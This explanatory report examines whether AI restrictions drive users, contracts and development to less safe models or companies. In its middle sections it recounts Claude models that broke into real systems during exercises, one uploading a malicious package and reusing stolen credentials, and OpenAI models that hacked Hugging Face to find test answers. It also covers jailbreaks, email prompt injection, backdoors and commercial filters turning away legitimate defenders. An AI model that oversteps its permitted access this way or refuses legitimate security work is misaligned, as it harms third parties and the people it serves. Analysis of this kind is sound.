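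The ranking has changed several times since. An American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was the most used in mid-September. In the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek received 26.5 per cent of requests, OpenAI 18.5 per cent, Zhipu 10.7 per cent and Anthropic 5.5 per cent, according to OpenRouter. Requests vary in length, so these shares should not be compared with the token shares from June. But Zhipu was still a major supplier months after Fable returned, by which time it was offering newer models.

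### Who is missing from OpenRouter's figures

OpenRouter covers a small and unusual part of the market. Its rankings leave out use of ChatGPT, the Claude app and AI companies' own APIs, as well as requests that OpenRouter's customers keep private. They also leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's users as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, mainly developers who want to be able to switch. The researchers expect businesses that have carefully tested a model for their own systems to move more slowly.

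The share of Fable 5 use that moved to GLM was probably higher on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because developers there can change models by editing a line of code. A Claude subscriber who wants GLM has to open an account with another company and leave old conversations behind, so most subscribers would find it easier to choose Opus from the menu.

Measuring spending instead of tokens would also give different results. Minevich reports that Anthropic had about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer but roughly half of all spending. If a customer moved a few expensive jobs away from Claude, the token totals would hardly change, but the loss could matter a good deal to Anthropic.

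OpenRouter's figures could understate the move to open-weight models. They cover GLM traffic sent to companies that host the model, but not use by people who downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own hardware. This group is probably small, because few people own machines that can run a model whose files take up about 1.5 terabytes.

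## Are the AI models people switch to less safe, and which users switch?

The leading open-weight models refuse fewer dangerous requests than the best-protected closed models, and nobody can supervise or recall a copy that someone runs privately. They are also several months behind in capability, so a malicious person who switches gets fewer refusals but usually worse help. Most people who switch probably have no harmful purpose. Nobody has measured how many malicious users switch when they lose access to a safeguarded model, and whether a restriction does more harm than good could depend on that number.

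### What "less safe" can mean

One AI model can be less safe than another because it answers more harmful requests, because nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it, or because it is capable of greater harm. An open-weight model can refuse fewer harmful requests and be harder to supervise than a safeguarded model, but also be less capable of dangerous work.

Suppose a criminal asks a powerful safeguarded model for help with attacks. The model gives usable help one time in ten, and each time it does, the criminal causes 10 units of damage. An open-weight model helps nine times in ten, but its help is only good enough to cause 4 units. The average damage per attempt is 1 unit with the safeguarded model and 3.6 with the open-weight one, so switching increases the damage. But if the criminal can get past the safeguards four times in ten, the safeguarded model leads to an average of 4 units per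 attempt, and switching slightly reduces the damage.

Supervision matters mostly over time, because a provider that notices an attack can ban the account, warn the victims and fix the weakness that let the request through. A developer permanently loses these options once it publishes a model's weights, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so an open-weight model may refuse fewer harmful requests in use than it did in tests.

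In August 2026, Zhipu held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks of security checks and said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these guardrails as temporary. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after its release, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

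Many people who use an open-weight model pay Zhipu or a hosting company to run it instead of downloading it. That company can usually log their requests and close their accounts. The amount of supervision a user escapes by switching therefore depends on both the new model and where it runs.

### How often open-weight and closed models refuse

The most detailed government comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals, and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests with that jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

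By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when the requests did not sound malicious. CAISI asked it to build exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, in ten tasks of up to 300 messages each. Security professionals do this work legitimately, so a refusal would not always be right. But a criminal can also leave a malicious purpose out of the request, which makes the good result on the first test less reassuring.

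GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer would score as high as an equally detailed correct one.

In these tests, the American models had the same filters the public gets, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters because someone running it privately would have none. That is the right comparison for a person who moves from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.2, but it may exaggerate the difference for someone who moves to a hosted version.

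Other tests found fewer refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve good or bad ends, and it refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the refusals barely slowed the testers.

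Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did no better. The two governments' institutes tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack a simulated company. The institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure the models' full ability, so the test doesn't show how often they would have refused.

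Closed models differ greatly from one another as well. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published scores from Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark. The maximum is 1, and a higher score is safer:

| Model | Weights | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Simple harmful requests (SimpleSafetyTests) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
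| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

By these scores, someone who switched from GPT-5 to Grok-4, a closed American model, ended up with a less cautious model than someone who switched to DeepSeek R1. All six models are now out of date, but newer closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the developers of open models, the companies behind these two can fix the problem for every user.

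A single safety score for a model can also be misleading. Anzen Research, a small independent group, audited Kimi K3 in two configurations and found that the provider's filter, access to the model's reasoning and the wording of the scenario each changed the group's estimates several-fold. The broad finding that Claude and GPT models refuse more than the leading Chinese open-weight models is credible because it appears in enough separate tests. The exact size of the difference isn't known, and it would change for a copy whose owner had removed the safeguards.

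### How far behind open-weight models are

The overall gap in ability between open-weight and closed models was about three months in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap seems to be longer for hacking, which matters more for judging harm. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 was six to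 seven months behind on a combined index of hacking tests. CAISI estimated a general gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, so the answer also depends on who is measuring and which tests they use.

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in capability, because closed models improved very quickly in the spring of 2026. The joint test of Kimi K3 included ExploitBench, which measures how well models build exploits for a web browser's software. The leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most severe outcome in that test is an exploit that lets an attacker run any program on the target, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 achieved on none.

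The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, the best American models reached step 28.5, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so completing the attack does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often made a good start on long attacks but finished none of them (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

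These results already understate what open-weight models can do. Zhipu reports in *GLM-5.3* that its August model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests, although only the later stages of training changed and the base model was the same. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

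Low prices can make up for some of the difference in ability, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But extra attempts don't help much if the model can't do a necessary step at all.

The comparisons of ability are also limited as evidence about switching because they test the American models with their filters off, and most customers can't get those versions. A malicious customer of the filtered service can use less of the model's ability than its score suggests, and how much less depends on how often they get past the filters. An attacker whom the filters usually stop could gain by switching to a weaker model that helps every time.

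### When safeguarded companies' own models cause harm

Capable models can cause harm that no user intends. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic called the behaviour reckless. In a later simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per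 cent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 per cent.

The models were running without the hacking filters that customers get. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are poor evidence that ordinary Claude customers are in danger, but they show that a supervised company can make a damaging mistake with a very capable model. A less capable model with the same faults would probably have done less damage.

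Nobody knows whether open-weight models behave better or worse in this respect. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. No one could do the same for GLM-5.2, because any records of private use are on thousands of separate machines.

### Ordinary users

Most switching may be harmless, because most people use AI for work such as writing code and answering email, where it makes no difference whether the model would help with a cyberattack. People also tend to switch for reasons that have little to do with safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that American companies were turning to Chinese open-weight models because they cost less, can be customised and perform almost as well as the best models, though it found much of this use hard to track.

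Ordinary users do face other risks, including hijacking. If an AI agent reads someone's email, an attacker can hide instructions in a message to try to make the agent follow them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks planted in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

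GLM-5.2 did better on publicly known hijacking attacks than some critics would expect. A commentary in Just Security proposed safety standards covering hijacking, jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and political bias, and argued that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them. GLM-5.2 did very well on the known hijacking attacks, but backdoors are harder to rule out, since a model could behave normally in every test and change its behavior only when given a secret trigger. The House committee warns about differences that ordinary evaluations may miss, but we can't estimate a rate of harm from that warning.

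Switching makes some users safer. A hospital or law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to an AI company, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model without the organization's consent. But the organization has to secure those machines itself, so the benefit depends on how well its staff can do that.

### Defenders and researchers whom safeguards turn away

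A company that refuses legitimate users' requests can push them to another model, even if it withdraws nothing. The clearest case is Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into its systems and stole login details. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which meant submitting real attack commands.

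The team first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Using its own hardware also kept the stolen login details inside the company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable, and the intruders as OpenAI models that were looking for the answers to a hacking test.

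The defenders' switch probably reduced harm, because they used the new model to contain an attack, even though it would usually be called "less safe" for its weaker refusals and lack of outside supervision. The filters harmed the defenders by delaying them, and the delay could have been much longer if no capable open-weight model had existed. Hugging Face advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

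SaferAI had a similar difficulty and could not complete its test because Claude Opus 4.7 refused too many requests. CAISI avoided the problem in its capability tests because it had access to versions of the American models with the filters off, which few independent researchers can get. AISI notes that some safety research requires model weights, so those researchers would use open-weight models even if closed models never refused them.

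These cases show that the effect exists but not how common it is. AI companies could estimate its frequency by taking a random sample of blocked requests, having security experts judge which were legitimate, and asking the customers who made those requests what they did next. The return of Fable 5 in July with a stricter filter would have been a good opportunity to do this.

Open-weight models help attackers as well as defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. He has a point about hospitals, but it applies to the decision whether to release dangerous models at all. Once a model is released, attackers have it anyway, and keeping it from defenders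 would only make things worse.

### What malicious users do after a ban

AI laboratories' misuse reports show that malicious users often use several AI models and regain access to services that have banned them. The reports contain little direct evidence that bans make people switch to open-weight models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's paid account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks. People running propaganda campaigns hid behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers and a succession of new accounts. All of them kept using Claude, so this is circumvention rather than switching. Another criminal group attacked about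 thirty AI companies in four days to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

These people could have downloaded an open-weight model but went to considerable trouble to use Claude, which suggests that they found it better or more convenient. Part of the explanation may be that someone with a stolen key pays nothing and the activity appears under the victim's name. They also chose Claude when open-weight models were weaker than they are now.

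Some customers changed models without knowing it. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to another model and stole their login details. A restriction that drives people to unofficial sellers could increase this kind of fraud, and a survey would count the victims as people who had kept using Claude.

OpenAI similarly says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that malicious groups may use different models at different stages of their work. A few months earlier, it had banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to improve phishing software they planned to run on DeepSeek, as Axios reported in *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had flagged a group that OpenAI had already disrupted. That group may have moved to Claude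 because of OpenAI's ban on it, or have been using both services all along.

Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that sells deepfake detection, told IT Brew (2025) that bad actors were "hopping between models when they get banned". That may well happen, but his claim goes further than OpenAI's statements, and his company benefits if people think bans are not enough. Confirming it would require the dates on which particular groups lost one service and began using another.

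The reports are also least able to detect switches to open-weight models, which are the switches that critics of restrictions fear. Anthropic can see a banned user who comes back with a stolen key, but not one who starts running GLM-5.2 at home. Even victims may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack on its systems but wrote several days later that it did not know which model was behind it. The lack of recorded switches to open-weight models is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

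Companies that host open-weight models could provide better evidence. If AI labs shared the technical traces of groups they had banned, the hosts could check whether the same groups opened accounts in the weeks after the ban. Police could also check which models are on the computers they seize.

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the extra danger a tool creates, given what people can already do with other tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a free model, a search engine or existing hacking software, another source of help adds little danger, and taking it away prevents little harm.

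Anthropic made an argument of this kind in June, when it objected that weaker models on the market could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. A Lawfare commentary describes the broader argument that open-weight models have become so useful for hacking that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious people. Lee's results with Firefox support this for some serious attacks. Limiting a closed model about as capable as GLM-5.3 would have a small benefit if attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead.

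The argument is much weaker for the best closed models. In the July tests, they could take control of a target in about half the tasks, while Kimi K3 never could. If only the best closed models can carry out an attack, losing access to them could prevent it altogether. That advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which recent evidence suggests would take several months. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare, but it helps only if they use it to find and repair flaws.

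The marginal risk from a restriction is also limited, because anyone could download GLM-5.2 whether or not Fable 5 was on sale. A restriction adds to the harm from an open-weight model only if it leads people to start using the model or to use it more.

This is a problem for the claim that restrictions push dangerous people to open-weight models. A malicious user who would do better with GLM-5.2 already has a good reason to leave Claude. Those who still use Claude may have found ways past its safeguards, and if they lose access they have to use a weaker model, which reduces the harm they can do.

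But people don't always choose the tool that suits them best. Some may never have tried an open-weight model, or may have given up after Claude refused them. If a restriction leads them to set up an open-weight model for their ordinary work, they will have an unsupervised model the next time they want help with something harmful. The feared effect depends mainly on this group, and nobody knows how large it is.

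There is also little recorded misuse of Fable 5 that withdrawing it could have prevented. In the cases Anthropic described in September, the only misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models was one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic could have missed some misuse, and the government was worried about what might happen as well as what had happened. Still, if the safeguards had already stopped nearly all misuse, withdrawing the model could have prevented very little, and even a few dangerous users switching to less safe models could have cancelled the benefit.

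### An example with a hundred dangerous users

Suppose a company withdraws its newest safeguarded model, which has a million users. A tenth of them move to an open-weight model, and the rest go back to the company's older model. Only 100 of the million want to carry out a serious cyberattack.

With the newest model, each of these 100 people has a 3 per cent chance of succeeding within a year, so they would cause three attacks on average. With the older model, the chance is 1 per cent. The open-weight model is weaker than the newest one but never refuses, and the table shows what happens if it gives them an 8 per cent chance or a 4 per cent chance:

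| Share of the 100 who move to the open-weight model | Expected attacks at an 8% chance each | Expected attacks at a 4% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 2.8 |

If dangerous users switch to the open-weight model at the same rate as everyone else, the withdrawal prevents more than one attack a year, whether that model gives them an 8 or a 4 per cent chance of a successful attack. The withdrawal increases the number of attacks if more than about 29 per cent of dangerous users switch when the chance is 8 per cent, or more than about 67 per cent when it is 4 per cent. If the chance is 3 per cent or less, the withdrawal cannot increase the number of attacks, however many of them switch.

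The roughly 100,000 harmless people who switch have no effect on the result, but they make it hard to see how many dangerous users switch. If 30 dangerous users move instead of 10, the open-weight model gains 20 more users out of about 100,000, which is far too few to notice in any record of total use. Even accurate OpenRouter figures for June might not show whether withdrawing Fable 5 made attacks more or less likely.

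Researchers could better estimate how likely an attack is to succeed by having people of different skill levels attempt simulated attacks with each model. The share of dangerous users who switch is harder to estimate, because they hide their activity and surveys would miss them.

The withdrawal's effect on defenders could also change the answer. Suppose security teams had been using the newest model to prevent two attacks a year by other criminals, and the older model can't do that work. If 10 per cent of the dangerous users switch and each of them then has an 8 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, the withdrawal reduces the expected total from three attacks to 1.7, but the two attacks that defenders no longer prevent raise it to 3.7. If the defenders can do the same work with an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, the total stays at 1.7.

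## Can restrictions move AI development and contracts to less careful companies?

Restrictions can move AI contracts and some AI development to less careful companies, but nobody has measured how much development moves. Total risk can still fall even if part of the restricted activity goes elsewhere. Climate economists have for decades studied a similar problem, in which a factory that has to pay for its carbon emissions may lose business to a foreign factory that doesn't.

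### How economists measure leakage

When a government puts a price on carbon dioxide, emissions inside its borders fall. Some emissions may rise elsewhere, as customers buy from foreign factories or companies build their next plant abroad. The *leakage rate* is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at home, which gives

**fall in total emissions = fall at home × (1 − leakage rate)**

If a carbon price cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes but causes foreign emissions to rise by 30 tonnes, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and global emissions fall by 70 tonnes. Global emissions rise only if the leakage rate is above 100 per cent. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimated a rate of about 70 per cent for a Danish carbon tax, so global emissions would still fall by about 30 per cent of Denmark's own reduction.

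Most estimates are lower than that. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that make companies hold permits for their emissions. Economic models of these schemes gave leakage rates from −8 to 90 per cent, with a mean of 27 per cent. A negative rate means emissions outside the scheme also fell, for example because foreign companies copied cleaner technology. Leakage was lower in models where the schemes covered more of the world. In one model, leakage from lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's effort.

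Studies of companies under real carbon-pricing schemes found no significant effect on international trade, perhaps because the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits. But they found that companies invested more in places without a carbon price, which could raise emissions there years later. In *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu studied manufacturing in 49 countries and found a median leakage rate of about 3 per cent and an average of 14 per cent. Rates above 100 per cent are possible, though. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 42 per cent that might exceed 100 per cent if it included the effects of higher American coal exports and greater gas production worldwide.

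The same AI work can be much more dangerous at one company than at another. Suppose a law stops a careful company from doing 100 units of work, and 40 of them move to a company whose work is three times as risky. The leakage rate is 40 per cent for activity but 120 per cent for risk, so the law has increased the danger. This is the break-even rule from earlier, applied to companies instead of products. Climate economists avoid the problem by counting tonnes of carbon dioxide, which do the same damage wherever a factory emits them, rather than tonnes of steel. AI risk has no such unit, so any leakage rate for it depends partly on a judgement about how much more dangerous the other company is.

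### Does stopping only hand over the lead?

Some leading AI companies say that if they stopped on their own, less careful rivals would take over. Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, Anthropic writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

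The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, notes that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

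The argument works only if stopping a careful laboratory adds more risk elsewhere than it removes. Suppose the laboratory's own models create 10 units of risk, and rivals would add 6 units if it stopped. The leakage rate is 60 per cent, and stopping still reduces total risk by 4 units. But if the laboratory's safety research would have made its rivals' models safer by 5 units, stopping increases total risk by 1 unit. The conclusion depends on how much that research helps other companies, and whether the laboratory could do it without building the most powerful models. Nobody has reliable estimates of either.

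Every AI company can think of itself as the careful one. If five companies each believe the other four would behave worse, none of them stops developing AI, even if all five would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It also has a commercial interest in concluding that it should keep going, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the argument wrong.

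If the leader stops, its rivals may slow down too, because they read its research, copy its products and sometimes train their own models on its models' answers. This would be a form of negative leakage, but it would only delay them. A rival that is six months behind and moves at half speed without a leader to follow would still reach the position where the leader stopped in a year. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind, rivals' dependence on the leader is a better argument for a short pause than for a long one.

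Demand may not fully transfer to rivals either. Most people who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June probably went back to an older Claude model, so rivals gained only some of its use, and less income to spend on their next models than if everyone had switched. However, when a laboratory stops training models, its rivals can hire the researchers and rent the computing power it no longer needs.

The most important reply is that a rule can cover every developer, while the argument is about one company acting alone. Anthropic itself wants outside bodies to judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, with similar standards across countries. The carbon models support this approach, since wider coverage leaves fewer places for the activity to go. A national law would still leave out foreign developers, so development and contracts could move to less careful companies abroad.

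### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August 2026 to reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the halt on 18 August. OpenAI said it stopped because its models had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

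Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But Anthropic would have kept working anyway, and nobody has shown that it sped up or won customers because OpenAI had paused. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed Astra's critical rating, and its *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards for Astra's release. A delay this short is weak evidence of what would happen if a laboratory stopped for a year.

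The new precautions may matter more than the pause because they use resources continuously. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to build or run models, so careful companies lose some of their competitive position even if they never pause.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

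OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still used the 2025 version to classify Astra in September. It did not mention the clause when it announced its pause.

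Anthropic's policy since July 2026 has no direct equivalent, but it limits when Anthropic promises to wait. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all its main competitors can make such a case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to wait until it does. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

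Anthropic's policy can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it doesn't commit to delaying a model to do so.

OpenAI's clause relies on the marginal-risk argument described earlier, which fits misuse better than accidents. If a model might break into other companies' systems on its own, as OpenAI's did in July, a rival's dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's less dangerous, because each badly controlled model can cause its own accident. A company that applied OpenAI's first condition strictly could therefore sometimes relax its filters against misuse, but rarely its controls on the model itself.

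Even for misuse, the clause could lead one company after another to weaken its safeguards. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 95, 80 and 30 per cent of dangerous requests. If the first two each lower their safeguards to just above the weakest company's, all three end up near 30 per cent. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would do little to prevent this, because a margin of one point is enough to meet it. The condition about overall risk should prevent it, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

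### What US chip controls have done to Chinese AI

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls are meant to keep China's military from gaining powerful AI. Critics fear that they also help create a Chinese chip industry that Washington can't influence, and encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights.

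It is hard to tell from Chinese models how much US export controls have affected their quality. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for Chinese customers to stay within the 2022 limits, and the US government banned its sale to China in 2023. So V3 shows that the first controls left a useful chip on sale, but it doesn't show that chips are unimportant. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese models still trail the best American ones, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

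China was building its own AI chips before 2022. Its government set up a large fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. The U.S. export controls kept out Nvidia's best chips, which gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American ones. But the controls kept out the most advanced chipmaking machines too, which made it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, so part of the move to Chinese chips was China's own choice.

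In principle, the leakage rate here is the extra computing power that Chinese chips provided because of the controls, divided by the American computing power that the controls kept out. It is probably below 100 per cent, because many Chinese buyers have paid extra for smuggled Nvidia chips, which few would have done if domestic chips had filled the whole gap.

The link between chip controls and open-weight models is weaker. A company with too few chips to serve many customers has a reason to publish its weights and let others run the model. But Zhipu and Tsinghua University released the weights of an earlier model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, two months before the controls began. Meta, which could buy all the chips it wanted, published weights too. Chinese companies may also publish weights to attract developers abroad who might not trust a service run from China.

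These causes overlap. Chinese developers smuggled chips, rented computers in other countries, found more efficient training methods and learned from American models while the US government kept changing the rules. A synthetic control like those in the German studies would need a group of countries that together resembled China but faced no export controls, and no such group exists. The export controls have not stopped China from producing strong models, but whether they delayed those models by two months or two years is still a matter of judgement.

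### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

When an AI company restricts how its models are used, a customer can move its contract elsewhere much faster than an industry can move in response to a law. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude became the first of the leading models to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use its suppliers' models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

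On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might control. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Two rivals were ready to take over. A few days before Trump's order, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to provide its Grok models for any lawful use in classified work. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the order. The parts of the contract that OpenAI published also allow all lawful purposes, but they bar the Pentagon from letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI kept its safety filters, ran the models only in the cloud and assigned its own security-cleared staff to the project. A few days later, after heavy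 criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence ruling out intentional surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's terms were looser on weapons, at least on paper, because its limit depends on what law and policy already require, while Anthropic's limits would have applied even to legal uses. The amended wording on surveillance looks closer to what Anthropic wanted, but much depends on how "intentional" is interpreted, and outsiders can't read the full contract.

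The 2025 safety scores described earlier give mixed evidence on whether the work went to less careful companies. OpenAI's model did slightly better than Anthropic's, and xAI's came last, though those tests are only loosely related to military use.

The contract and the forbidden uses also have separate leakage rates. Anthropic may have lost all its classified work to rivals, but it meant to restrict only surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the new suppliers' terms also prevent those uses, little of what Anthropic wanted to stop has moved. If they don't, Anthropic's refusal achieved less than the company hoped. Even then, on those two uses, the refusal left the public worse off only if the replacement models are more dangerous in that role than Claude would have been. The harm is harder to judge in ordinary military work, where the Pentagon lost a model it had chosen and Anthropic lost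 any influence over how the Pentagon uses AI.

### When a weak rule makes the model's maker do less

A badly placed rule can make an AI product less safe even if no customer changes supplier. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which one company makes a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use. Laufer's example in Fast Company Middle East is an application that writes doctors' clinical notes.

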